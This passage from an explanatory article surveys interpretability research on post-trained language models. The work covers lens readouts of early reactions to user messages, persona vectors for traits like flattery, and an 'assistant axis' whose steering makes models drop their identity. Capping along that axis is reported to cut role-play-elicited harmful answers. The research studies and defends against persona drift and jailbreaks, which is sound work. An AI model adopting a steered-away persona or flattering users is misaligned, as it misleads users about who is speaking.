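This could affect conversions too. If the Python function in the digit example has a bug, the model might be less likely to point it out when translating a function it wrote itself than when translating the same code pasted in by the user. Chen and colleagues didn't test code, so this is only a guess.

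### Reacting before the user has finished

Gurnee and colleagues found evidence that post-training changes what a model represents at the user's tokens. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they used the Jacobian lens to compare a production model with the base model it came from. In one pair of prompts, a user reports taking either 1,000 mg of Tylenol, a standard dose, or 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, and says "all my pain is gone". The researchers read the vector at "is", before the user has asked for anything.

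The post-trained model's top words included "safely" and "maximum" for the standard dose, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the overdose. The base model's top words were "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. The post-trained model seems to have represented whether the dose was safe partway through the message, while the base model's readout reflected only the nearby text.

Another test used nine prompts in which the user mentions a bereavement while asking a practical question, such as how to preserve a relative's letters. The base and post-trained models both expressed sympathy in their replies, where words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked highly. In the post-trained model, these words also ranked at or near the top during the user's message, more so than in the base model. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that after post-training, the model can use positions in the user's message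 to represent the assistant's reactions because it no longer has to predict what the user will write. Leaving user messages out of the training loss would remove the need for that prediction.

The evidence has some weaknesses. The sets of prompts are small, and "grief" could describe the user's situation instead of the assistant's reaction to it, though "WARNING" is harder to explain that way. A lens readout depends on the later layers as well as the vector, and post-training can change both. The base model evidently didn't need such clear early reactions, since it wrote similar replies without them. The comparison also didn't include an intervention to test whether the post-trained model's reply depends on what appeared at "is".

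Still, if the readouts are accurate, prefill encodes the user's message and can also leave an assessment of it in the cache, where every position in the reply can attend to that assessment. This makes it hard to strictly separate reading the request during prefill from answering it during decoding.

The causal mask prevents these early reactions from depending on a request that comes later in the message. A general reaction such as "dangerous" might be useful whether the user later asks for medical advice or a French translation, but the model can't start translating while it is processing "is".

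The last template tokens before a reply also carry information about the reply. When a system prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play another character, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly at the word "Assistant", which introduces the answer. They didn't when the model played its usual role, or in the base model. Since "disclaimer" appeared nowhere in the conversations, the model seems to represent the coming reply as out of character.

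However, a reaction in the readout doesn't always affect what the model writes. In another test, the researchers made the model begin its answer by choosing an option it normally rejects. "BUT" appeared strongly in the post-trained model's readout, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option.

### Directions for the assistant's character

Other researchers have looked for directions that control how a reply sounds and who seems to be speaking. Lambert describes persona vectors, steering vectors that Chen and colleagues (2025, a different group) developed for traits such as flattery. A language model writes some system prompts that encourage the trait and others that discourage it, and the researchers compare the model's average vectors over the two sets of responses. Lambert reports that adding the resulting vector strengthens the trait, and that how strongly the vector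 is present at the last prompt token predicts how strongly the reply will show the trait. The prompt state therefore seems to contain information about tone as well as content.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to whole characters. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each. A judge model removed responses that didn't show the role, and the researchers averaged the vectors from the rest.

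The main direction of variation was similar in all three models, with analysts and reviewers at one end and bards and ghosts at the other. The models' default assistant lay close to the analyst end. The assistant axis is the average vector for the default assistant minus the average vector for all the fully played roles.

Steering a model along the axis changes its behavior. When Qwen was asked for its name while playing a debugger, it normally answered that it was Qwen. When researchers steered it away from the assistant end, it answered that it was Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose.

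Lu and colleagues also tried to keep the models near the assistant end by setting a minimum value $\tau$ for the vector's component along the axis:

$$h'=h-v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0).$$

If $v$ has length 1 and $\tau$ is 5, the rule adds 2 units of $v$ when the component is 3 and leaves the vector unchanged when it is 6. In Qwen and Llama, this reduced by nearly 60% the harmful answers to prompts that used role-play to elicit them, without lowering overall scores on four ability tests. The researchers chose the layers and threshold partly by comparing these same scores, so the result may be somewhat optimistic.

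In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when they helped with coding and writing, and moved away from it when the conversation was about emotional problems or the nature of AI. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that position changed from the previous reply. This suggests that the model works out much of its character anew for each reply, although the user's latest message also depends on the earlier conversation.

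The axis is relevant to format as well as character. Requests for a particular writer's voice were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant end. The axis was built from averages over the words of each response, so it probably mixes the speaker's identity with the style of the text. A model playing a bard, for example, both claims to be a bard and writes like one. If a user asks a model to rewrite a plain paragraph in a bard's voice, the model might move along this axis even if it is only converting the style.

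### New representations or redirected ones

Some evidence suggests that post-training mostly redirects representations that the base model already has. Lu and colleagues steered the base models of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B with the assistant axis taken from their post-trained versions. When they steered towards the assistant end, sentences beginning "My job is to" more often described therapists, consultants and similar roles, and less often religious purposes. The axis seems to build on the idea of a helpful professional, which the base models had already learned from ordinary text. Lu and colleagues think associations such as being an AI came later.

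They also found nearly the same main directions in the base and post-trained versions of Gemma, but this is weaker evidence because they gave the base model the responses that the post-trained model had written. Any model that can tell a bard's writing from an analyst's would probably represent the two differently, whether or not it could play either role.

Davidson and colleagues found that some base models could use instruction vectors but not build them well themselves. This also suggests that post-training changes when and where a model uses an ability more than it changes the ability itself. The Tylenol result may have a similar explanation, because the base model could produce a suitable reply but didn't clearly represent the danger until later.

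The evidence that post-training creates new representations comes mainly from how models treat the assistant's own role. When Gurnee and colleagues told models not to think about a concept while copying a sentence, the concept usually appeared in the readouts anyway. Words beginning with "fail" then appeared in 93% of trials in the post-trained model and 17% in the base model. The base model clearly has the concept of failure, so post-training may have added the connection between that concept and the assistant's own performance. However, the researchers didn't show that the failure itself, rather than the instruction, produced these words.

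Li and colleagues also compare three models with the same architecture. Qwen3.8-27B sets assistant messages apart, while Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B don't, so the difference most likely comes from training. Li and colleagues suspect reinforcement learning on tasks in which the model has to keep its own actions separate from users' messages and tool results. But the three models may also differ in their pretraining, and the template's empty reasoning block complicates the comparison. A better test would run the same messages through one model's checkpoints before and after each stage of post-training.
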